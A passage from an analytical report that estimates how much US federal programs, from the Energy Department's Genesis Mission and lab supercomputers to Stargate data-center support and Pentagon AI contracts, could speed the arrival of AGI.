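The 2027 budget request would have moved money on a larger scale. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that it would cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, and give $1.2 billion to a new Office of AI and Quantum. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* put the total for Gil's programs at $8.38 billion, $116 million more than in 2026. Their total funding would thus have stayed about the same, with AI and quantum computing gaining roughly what the Office of Science lost.

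Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), Gil says the mission is "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having." The department is running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

Another dispute is over money that Congress had already approved for other research. Almeida (2026), writing on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, alleged that nuclear physicists learned in March that their program budgets for 2026 would fall by about a third. Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding roughly steady, but Almeida said the department was moving research money to Genesis. Gil rejected reports of such diversion in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. In April he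 had defended the cuts proposed for 2027, telling Semafor (2026) that AI makes research more efficient and that private capital is filling the gap.

A blog post is weak evidence for a cut of that size, but such a cut might not show clearly in a program's total budget. The 2026 budget for high energy physics, a neighboring program, was $1.235 billion, of which $431 million was for research and the rest was for running facilities and construction projects (Department of Energy, 2026). If officials moved 10% of the whole budget to Genesis and took it all from research, research funding would fall by 29%. To settle the dispute, the department would have to publish how much each program spent on research grants before and after Genesis began.

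The company pledges are new to the government, but they do little for a race to AGI. Eleven companies account for $2.4 billion of them, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. The companies presumably value these credits at the prices they charge customers, so their actual cost would be lower. In July, Microsoft announced a separate $60 million, which Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, calls "a mere drop in the bucket". That sum includes $40 million of credits spread over three years.

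A state push for AGI would give frontier developers more compute. In these federal programs, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are giving some of their compute to government-backed scientists. That leaves slightly less for their own training runs, unless the chips would otherwise have been idle.

### The laboratory supercomputers

The department's main AI computing plans involve five machines at three national laboratories. The chips, partners and dates below come from 2025 announcements, except for Lux's chip model.

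| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Main partners | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Early 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | None given |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Dell, Nvidia | Late 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | AMD, HPE | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |

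Lux is running, though later than AMD had planned, and entered the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). That ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI training requires, so it is a poor guide to Lux's capacity for AI. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) of November 24 still calls Lux the mission's first AI supercomputer, which suggests Equinox has missed its date. Solstice was one of the three machines that the rejected $1.2 billion would have supported.

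The laboratories may not control all of this computing time. A department official told Reuters in October 2025 that the companies would supply the machines and capital for Lux and Discovery, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. The arrangement lets the government get a large computer with little money up front.

A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so Equinox and Solstice together would have about 275,000 H100 equivalents. They would draw roughly 230 megawatts if they needed as much power per unit of computing as xAI's Colossus 2. If Lux, Doudna and Discovery together add as much computing as Solstice, which is a guess, the five systems would have 525,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of what Colossus 2 already has at a single site.

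The time gain would be small even if the department gave all five machines to one frontier developer. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and would have about 7 million now if its compute quadrupled this year. Adding 525,000 gives k = 1.075, and the gain is

ln 1.075 / ln 4 = 0.052 years, or 19 days.

Anthropic is smaller, so it would gain about four weeks. With only Equinox and Solstice, OpenAI would gain 10 days and Anthropic 15 days. But most of these chips are not running yet. If all five machines opened at the end of 2027, when OpenAI might have 28 million H100 equivalents, it would gain five days.

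The National AI Research Resource, by contrast, is meant to give academic researchers time on public and donated computers. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years, but the pilot has relied mostly on what agencies and companies already had. It divides its capacity among hundreds of projects, which helps researchers who could not otherwise afford AI chips but gives no project close to enough computing for a frontier training run. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced that the foundation has since joined Genesis as well.

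### Indirect routes to AGI

Federal research could save AI developers more time by improving technology they all use, such as chips. If it made all AI chips 10% more powerful at the same cost, a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would reach a given level of compute about 25 days sooner. That is more time than OpenAI would save by owning all five machines.

One of Genesis's challenges is to combine AI with data from chip fabrication and testing to develop more efficient chips, including for AI. The Phase II awards include a project at Fermilab to design chips quickly for space, high radiation and extreme cold. Data centers have no use for such chips, but the design methods might carry over to data-center chips. Private firms can also use the machines. EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026) describes the company's plan to train a model for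 semiconductor and communications design on Lux, though the company has given no start date. Design software is likely to help before new materials do, because manufacturers take years to adopt a new material. But Nvidia and Google already use AI to design their own chips, so some of these improvements would probably come without Genesis.

In energy, the grid projects could matter sooner than fusion. Gil is targeting commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is too late to help if AGI arrives this decade, and the first few plants would supply very little of the power data centers use. GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. Faster simulation could shorten the studies that a power plant or data center must pass before it connects to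 the grid, but it would not shorten the queues for turbines and transformers.

The mission also aims to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department announced a graduate fellowship and $96 million for early-career researchers in October. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that new doctorates peak about ten years after an increase in research funding, so most of these people would arrive late. They would mainly learn to use AI in fields such as physics and biology, though a few might move to frontier developers. Budget cuts also work against the training goal. Liu (2026) points out in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the agencies leading the AI effort face large cuts themselves, and university grants pay for many graduate students.

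Scientific data may be the most promising route to speeding up AGI. Government data helped China's facial recognition firms, and the Energy Department and NASA hold enormous collections that companies lack. NASA's challenge alone covers more than 150 petabytes. Telescope images cannot replace the text that frontier developers are running short of, but records of experiments could be valuable for reinforcement learning, because a real result shows whether a model's prediction was right. The autonomous laboratories planned under Genesis, where robots run experiments with little human help, could produce many such records. The data would speed up AGI only if the government shared it with frontier developers and skill at predicting experiments carried over to other work. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing existing datasets for AI still takes a huge amount of effort.

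Early federal orders for new hardware matter much less now than when the government was the main buyer of integrated circuits. The department's deal with AMD for Lux and Discovery is worth $1 billion, about a thousandth of private spending on data centers and chips in 2026. It may help AMD compete with Nvidia, but AMD was already selling the MI355X to commercial customers. A federal order could make a real difference in quantum computing, which has few buyers. The department has started a $215 million program to make quantum computers scientifically useful by 2028, but they have no established role in training large AI models.

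None of these effects is measurable yet. The first-year achievements that the department lists are all inputs to research (297 projects, 369 institutions, 33 research challenges, the company pledges and one working supercomputer). GridFM's billion scenarios are a target. When the department announced the Phase II awards, Gil said the teams had already demonstrated what is possible, but he gave no measure of how much faster their research had become. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil wants people to judge the mission partly by whether it creates frontier models tailored to science. A model could meet that criterion by doing one kind of research very well without being any closer to AGI.

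## US government help for private data centers

Companies are building far more AI computing capacity than the federal laboratories, so the government might save more time by helping companies finish their data centers than by buying its own machines. The best-known private project is Stargate, which President Trump announced at the White House on January 21, 2025. RTÉ reported it as a private investment of up to $500 billion. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out a plan to spend that $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The plan included no American public money, and the first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi.

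The government did not start the construction either. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, workers began clearing land for the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024, eight months before the announcement and under a different president.

### What Stargate has built

In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI announced that it had already passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the total consists of signed contracts, and that Stargate has become a brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. The total includes two gigawatts from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

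The table starts with the seven sites in Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, *OpenAI Stargate*, and adds a much larger site that OpenAI leased in August.

| Site | Planned power (gigawatts) | Known financing | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | $7.1 billion loan for six of the eight buildings | Six buildings delivered by September 2026, probably all eight running by November |
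| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | $23 billion loan | First building due to run in August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | $18 billion loan | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | $1.8 billion invested in the developer | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | About $15 billion in loans | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | $16 billion in debt and equity | Under construction |
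| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Some land cleared |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 10 | Guarantee from Nvidia | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

Private lenders and investors supplied or lined up about $79 billion for five of these sites. JPMorgan led the Abilene loan (CoStar's *First Stargate data center project lands $7.1 billion construction loan*). It also arranged the Shackelford County and Wisconsin loans with a Japanese bank (Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025)). About 20 banks joined the New Mexico loan (Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025)). The Michigan money came from Blackstone, funds managed by PIMCO, and the developer (Bank of America (2026)). These sums probably don't cover most of the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* puts the full cost of the Shackelford County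 campus at $53 billion, more than twice its loan.

Abilene is the only one of these sites known to be running. Epoch AI estimates that it has about a million H100 equivalents and has cost $31.2 billion, or 6% of the original $500 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. If OpenAI now has about 7 million H100 equivalents, then by the time gain formula OpenAI is about six weeks ahead of where it would be without Abilene. Helping to finish one such site a few months sooner would therefore gain much less than six weeks.

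Abilene took 29 months from first land clearing to estimated completion, which is normal for its size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of two to two and a half years to reach one gigawatt. Abilene's setbacks were mostly physical, and cheaper federal credit would not have fixed them. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, trouble with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and the third and fourth buildings missed their planned finish in March 2026. Cheaper credit also would not have fixed the gas supply problems in New Mexico, which could cause a delay of a year or two, according to a SemiAnalysis report covered by ServerNews (2026).

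### Permits and federal land

The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists faster permits as one of the administration's main contributions. On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up their reviews of large data centers and the power plants and lines that serve them, and to offer federal land for these projects. The order covers projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. A builder who wants to fill in a wetland, for example, usually needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Construction can start earlier if agencies do their reviews at the same time instead of one after another.

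For most Stargate sites, however, state and local officials make many of the decisions. The Shackelford campus plans to run on its own gas engines, and its first state permit covered less than half of the power it needs. Texas then stopped approving such plants for two months. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state did not grant a permit for 620 engines and almost 2.6 gigawatts until November 19, 2026. The state's governor-elect has said she would pause all data center permits until Texas adopts new rules, and a president could not override that pause by speeding up federal agencies.

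Pike County, Ohio, is a better test because the federal government owns part of the land. The site surrounds the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, where the government has spent billions of dollars on cleanup. In April 2025 the Energy Department named Portsmouth among 16 of its properties as possible sites for AI data centers, with the goal of having some running by the end of 2027. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment there. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the data center on a mix of private and federal land. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, after the department's target date, and the rest by 2032.

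The land saves time partly because the first phase can mostly use existing power lines and the department already has a water system on the site. The campus was also the first computing project to enter FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates reviews and publishes their deadlines. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports a target of late December 2026 for the main federal reviews. FAST-41 doesn't waive environmental laws or bind the state. In July Ohio's environmental agency found the project's water-quality application incomplete, and a state board still has to approve the first gas plant and a new 50-mile transmission line.

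If federal help opened the first phase at the start of 2028 instead of six months later, its 800 megawatts would run about 2 million H100 equivalents, assuming the chips that Epoch AI projects for Shackelford. OpenAI might have 28 million by then, so the earlier opening would put it less than three weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be, and that gain would disappear by mid-2028, when the site would have opened anyway. Faster permits are still worth having because they cost little, and they could matter more for the later phases, which depend on new power plants.

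The government has intervened most heavily in that power supply. In March 2026 it announced a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant for the site, with $33.3 billion of the $550 billion that Japan had promised to invest under a trade deal, according to Reuters (2026). The US government would own the plant, according to a trade report by Oladimeji (2026). So far the developer is seeking approval for only about 2 gigawatts. It plans to begin construction in early 2027 and start the first units in the third quarter of 2028.

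This is probably the form of federal help in Ohio that private money would have been least likely to replace, since few private investors would put $33 billion into power plants for one data center campus. Turbine supply remains a problem, because the whole plant would take about five and a half months' worth of GE Vernova's planned annual output. Unless turbine makers expand in response, building this plant will delay some other project.

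### Loans, guarantees and purchases

A federal loan guarantee makes private debt cheaper. If it cuts the interest rate by three percentage points on $10 billion of debt, the borrower saves $300 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for capacity, and the saving would cover about one week of rent at that rate. A company willing to pay such rents is unlikely to abandon a data center over the interest rate.

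The guarantee saves time only if financing is holding the site up. If lenders would otherwise hesitate for nine months while the grid connection and turbines are ready, it could save all nine, but it saves none if banks will lend today and the grid connection is two years away. Finance was not the slowest step at Shackelford. Several banks had committed to the $23 billion loan by early September 2025, about a month after land clearing began, but Epoch AI does not expect the first building to run until August 2027.

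A guarantee may also save less than three percentage points on some projects. The banks discussed charging 2.5 points above a benchmark rate for the New Mexico loan, according to Power Progress. Even a guarantee that removed that whole margin would save $250 million a year on $10 billion.

A guarantee could help more by letting developers borrow a larger share of the cost. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of its own money and each site costs $10 billion. If banks lend 80% of the cost, it can build one site. If a guarantee persuades them to lend 90%, it can build two. A guarantee could therefore add capacity when a developer is short of its own capital, provided that chips and power are available for the second site.

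The Energy Department has so far lent mainly to power companies. In October 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion of debt for American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines, and in November it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor loan seems to have made little difference, because Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy the reactor's power for 20 years and Constellation was already working on the restart. Better transmission lines address a more serious shortage, but a regulated utility can usually recover the cost of such work from its customers, so American Electric Power might have done much of the rebuilding without the guarantee.

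Microsoft's contract is an offtake agreement, and OpenAI's lease in Ohio similarly gives SB Energy a customer before it builds. The government could sign contracts like these. They would add little for data centers, because private buyers already commit for 20 years, but could help suppliers that can't find such buyers more. In July 2025 the Defense Department promised the rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and a decade of guaranteed buyers for magnets from a new factory. A similar promise to a maker of transformers or memory chips would affect AI more directly.

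### Tax credits and equity stakes

A tax credit pays part of a company's costs without an official choosing each project. Companies that build chip factories in the United States can already get one, and in 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the investment. A company can claim it only once the factory or equipment goes into service, so taxpayers don't pay for abandoned projects.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend the credit to the wider AI supply chain. Extending it to data centers would be very expensive. A 35% credit on the $53 billion Shackelford campus would cost $18.6 billion. Applied to all of the $800 billion that five hyperscalers may invest in 2026, it would cost $280 billion, more than an Apollo-sized program would cost in a year. The actual cost would be lower because much of that spending is abroad or on other things, but most of the money would still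 go to data centers that companies were building anyway. The case is better for factories that make electrical transformers, where demand after the AI boom is uncertain and a larger credit might persuade an owner to expand.

An equity stake gives the government shares in return for its money. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from awards it had already made to Intel, so the deal added no public funding. Intel received $5.7 billion sooner than planned, and the government dropped construction milestones attached to the grants. The deal therefore relieved Intel's shortage of cash but made it less certain that the money would produce factories on schedule.

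Any benefit for AI would also take years. Intel's factories matter for AI only if designers such as Nvidia move orders to them from TSMC. Intel may be able to help sooner with the advanced packaging it offers, which was one of the chip production steps in shortest supply in 2025. It does not make high-bandwidth memory.

By mid-2026 the argument was about AI companies giving the government shares. Trump wanted stakes that could benefit the public, and OpenAI reportedly proposed giving the government 5% of itself, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). That stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Giving away shares might earn OpenAI political goodwill, but it would not bring in any money for data centers.

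### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop" for the company's infrastructure spending. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". According to Storyboard18, she said the guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let OpenAI take on more debt against its equity. Critics asked why taxpayers should guarantee a private company's loans. Friar then wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point".

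David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI the next day. Hours later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", according to Tom's Hardware. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. On November 7, officials told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

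Altman's denial did not rule out other kinds of help. Senator Warren's office (2026) points out that in March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. The administration's refusal was also narrower than it sounded, because Trump's July order had told the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support for large data center projects. That support could include loans, guarantees, tax incentives and offtake agreements. In Ohio the administration has since provided land, coordinated permits and arranged Japanese money for a power plant.

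OpenAI got its backstop from Nvidia instead. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support the financing of the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus and to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia will cover the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owner recovers from a new tenant or a sale, up to $105 billion. OpenAI would then have to reimburse Nvidia. This is much the same protection that Friar had described, except that Nvidia's shareholders bear the risk. They also stand to profit from hardware sales. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), the campus will use only Nvidia's hardware and could hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of it.

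### Who bears the risk

Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that federal support would let AI companies keep the profits from risky borrowing and leave taxpayers with the losses. In *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), she compares this to earlier cases in which companies took on so much debt that the government had to rescue them to protect the economy. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025), published two days after Friar spoke, had already argued that technology companies are not like banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and no company there is too big to fail.

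That answers the fear of a future bailout, but not the objection to a guarantee. A government that guarantees a loan must pay if the borrower defaults, even if the borrower matters little to the economy. Lenders charge the extra interest largely because they might lose money, and a guarantee moves that loss to taxpayers while leaving the chance of failure about the same. When banks and Nvidia are already willing to take that risk, Warren is mostly right about what a guarantee for a data center would do.

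Her argument is weaker for power and transmission. These take longer to build than data centers and can serve other customers if an AI company fails, so the public would be left with something more useful than aging chips. The government can also speed up construction without paying for all of it. In Ohio, for example, SB Energy has agreed to pay for the transmission lines, which will cost $4.2 billion. If the AI company there failed, however, someone would still have to find other buyers for the electricity from a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in a rural county.

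A downturn would make the choice harder. If demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI might miss its rent just as Nvidia's own sales were falling, and lenders would start to doubt Nvidia's guarantee. They would have little reason to doubt a federal guarantee, so it could keep construction going where it would otherwise stop. A federal guarantee would therefore have far more effect on construction than it would today, but it would also be far more likely to cost taxpayers money.

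## Defense and intelligence money for AI developers

The Defense Department has a far larger budget than the Energy Department, but it has offered frontier developers very little money by their standards. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI reached agreements of the same size that summer.

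Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government can spend under it, and actual payments may be much lower. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late 2026, so the full amount, paid in a single year, would equal 0.4% of its revenue. Anthropic spends $200 million on compute about every two days. All four ceilings together equal about seven hours of the private spending that TrendForce forecast for 2026.

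In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A White House fact sheet lists these agreements without dollar amounts. Intelligence agencies keep most of their contracts secret, so the public figures mainly cover the military.

These agreements mostly give the government access to models that companies have already built for other customers. Such sales fund new models only with the revenue left after covering the cost of running existing ones, whereas a development contract funds research before there is anything to sell. In CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, describes the government as a major customer of a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

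### The 2027 budget request

The Pentagon has asked for much more money to build its own computers. The administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, included $58.5 billion for AI and a network linking the military services' sensors and commanders. The table combines figures from Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

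| Item | Amount requested | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $46 billion over several years, with $29.5 billion planned for 2027 | Secure data centers, chips and supercomputers that the government owns |
| Applying AI | $6.8 billion | Fitting commercial and in-house AI into military systems and offices |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Software for commanders |
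| AI research | $2.2 billion | New techniques for military and business use |

Only the money in the last row is clearly for developing AI techniques, and it is less than private companies spend on data centers and chips in one day. Most of the Arsenal money would go to builders and chipmakers.

Congress may not provide the Arsenal money. The administration wanted it to come from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, as part of $350 billion for defense. One budget line, for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", has no regular annual funding, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. In November, House Armed Services Committee chairman Mike Rogers said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil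 $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He added that any smaller bill would have to cover the defense budget shortfall caused by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would preserve part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into the regular budget, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The priorities the committee names for extra funding include munitions, drones and missile defense but not AI computing, though the list is not exhaustive.

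### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He gave them 120 days to change their procurement rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors.

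Within the same 120 days, officials were to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve would work. The firm also asks whether companies that want government contracts will feel obliged to take part.

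The important part for compute is a roadmap, due within 90 days, or by about September 3, on how agencies would get enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities and a test range. The White House does not appear to have published it. Trump did not order officials to publish it, and he also asked for a classified annex, so they may have finished it in secret. If they did, it has had no visible effect on construction.

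The memorandum provides no money, and agencies can carry it out only with what Congress appropriates. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds. Lackey (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that none of it was specifically for the AI software that Trump wanted agencies to adopt. The Iran war had drained the accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which military commands also use to buy most of this software. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells AI planning software to the military, so he has an interest in a bigger budget for it.

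Even with full funding, the memorandum would mainly shorten the time between a model's release and its military use, which would do little to speed up development of the next model.

### The break with Anthropic

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or significantly change a military AI system without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Both provisions came after a dispute with Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was then using throughout its classified systems.

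Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency industrial law. Anthropic refused on February 26.

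The next day Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it claimed contained every safety term Anthropic had wanted. Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that if the government broke those terms, OpenAI's only remedy would be to end the contract. That remedy offers little protection, given how the government had just treated Anthropic.

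On March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 2. On September 10 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that keeping Claude in military systems posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The dissenting judge thought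 the law was meant for suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

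### Whether developers need the Pentagon

Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, the same quarter it lost its $200 million Pentagon contract. By then, $200 million was less than 1% of its annualized revenue. A leading developer can do without defense money while commercial demand is this strong, but a smaller company, or a leading one after a collapse in demand, might not be able to.

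The Pentagon's power over a developer's suppliers is a greater danger. Hegseth's first announcement barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic runs largely on chips from Amazon and Google, which both do business with the military, so enforcing the ban might have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Duffy argues that no available law authorized such a broad ban. The much narrower designation that survived in court restricts only the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

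The dispute probably had little effect on when AGI arrives. Palantir's Maven system for the military now uses models from OpenAI and xAI instead of Claude, so the revenue mostly moved from one frontier developer to others.

### How defense demand could speed up AGI

The effect of revenue is the easiest to calculate. If a developer with Anthropic's compute budget of almost $40 billion a year received $200 million and spent it all on compute, its compute would rise by 0.5%. With compute growing fourfold a year, the developer would reach a given level just over a day sooner. If it received the entire $6.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for applying AI, the gain would be about six weeks. But several vendors would share that money, and much of it would pay for fitting AI into weapons and office systems. Defense orders are now too small a share of the market to shape the AI industry the way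 missile orders shaped the early chip industry.

Secure computing sites would add more compute if Congress paid for them. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing, $29.5 billion would buy about 900,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI would gain about eight days if all of them were running by the end of 2027 and it could use them all. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the Pentagon plans hardened buildings approved for highly classified work, which cost more than ordinary data centers. The Pentagon also wants the chips for government work, so developers would benefit only if they could train their own models at the sites. In the meantime, the Pentagon's order would compete with theirs for chips and memory.

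The memorandum calls for agencies to provide a cheaper form of security by helping willing companies protect their models and data centers, for example by sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. This could slow foreign rivals that rely on stolen or copied models. It would speed up the leading developers only if security problems were holding them back.

Access to military data seems less promising. Unlike the Chinese facial recognition firms that worked with police video, a developer can't put classified data into a model it sells to the public. The memorandum requires agencies to exchange data and models with one another, but not with developers.

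Military users could still give developers difficult problems, such as planning operations or defending networks. But the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, may so far be too limited to teach developers much. One official told Vincent that other software could not connect to the platform's models and that he or she could not build agents there. The official estimated that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, but it suggests commercial customers are giving developers more useful experience.

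Political protection could matter more than any of these because it could affect the whole industry. If defense officials persuaded the government to drop a rule that would have delayed every American training run by a month, the speedup could approach a month. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration favors cooperation with AI companies over regulation. But it has many reasons for this, including economic growth and competition with China, so it is hard to tell how much defense demand adds.

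Selling to the military does not guarantee an AI developer protection from government action. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models more than on any other developer's, yet Anthropic became the first American frontier developer to receive a supply-chain designation. In June the government also ordered it to suspend two of its models. Large AI contractors may also face more oversight. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for them.

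### What defense work costs a developer

Military customers need versions of a model that run on separate, secure networks, and a developer has to assign staff to build and maintain them. The formula for research output used earlier gives a sense of how many researchers the developer could spare. With equal weights on compute and researchers, a 0.5% increase in compute raises research output by about 0.25%, and losing 0.5% of the researchers cancels that gain. For changes this small, the result hardly depends on how well compute can replace people.

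A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore break even on a $200 million contract if it moved five of them to defense work, and its research would slow slightly if it moved ten. This calculation may understate the contract's benefit, because much of the work could go to engineers who do no frontier research, whom the company could hire with some of the money. But it also assumes that the government pays the full $200 million in one year and that serving the military has no other drawbacks for the company.

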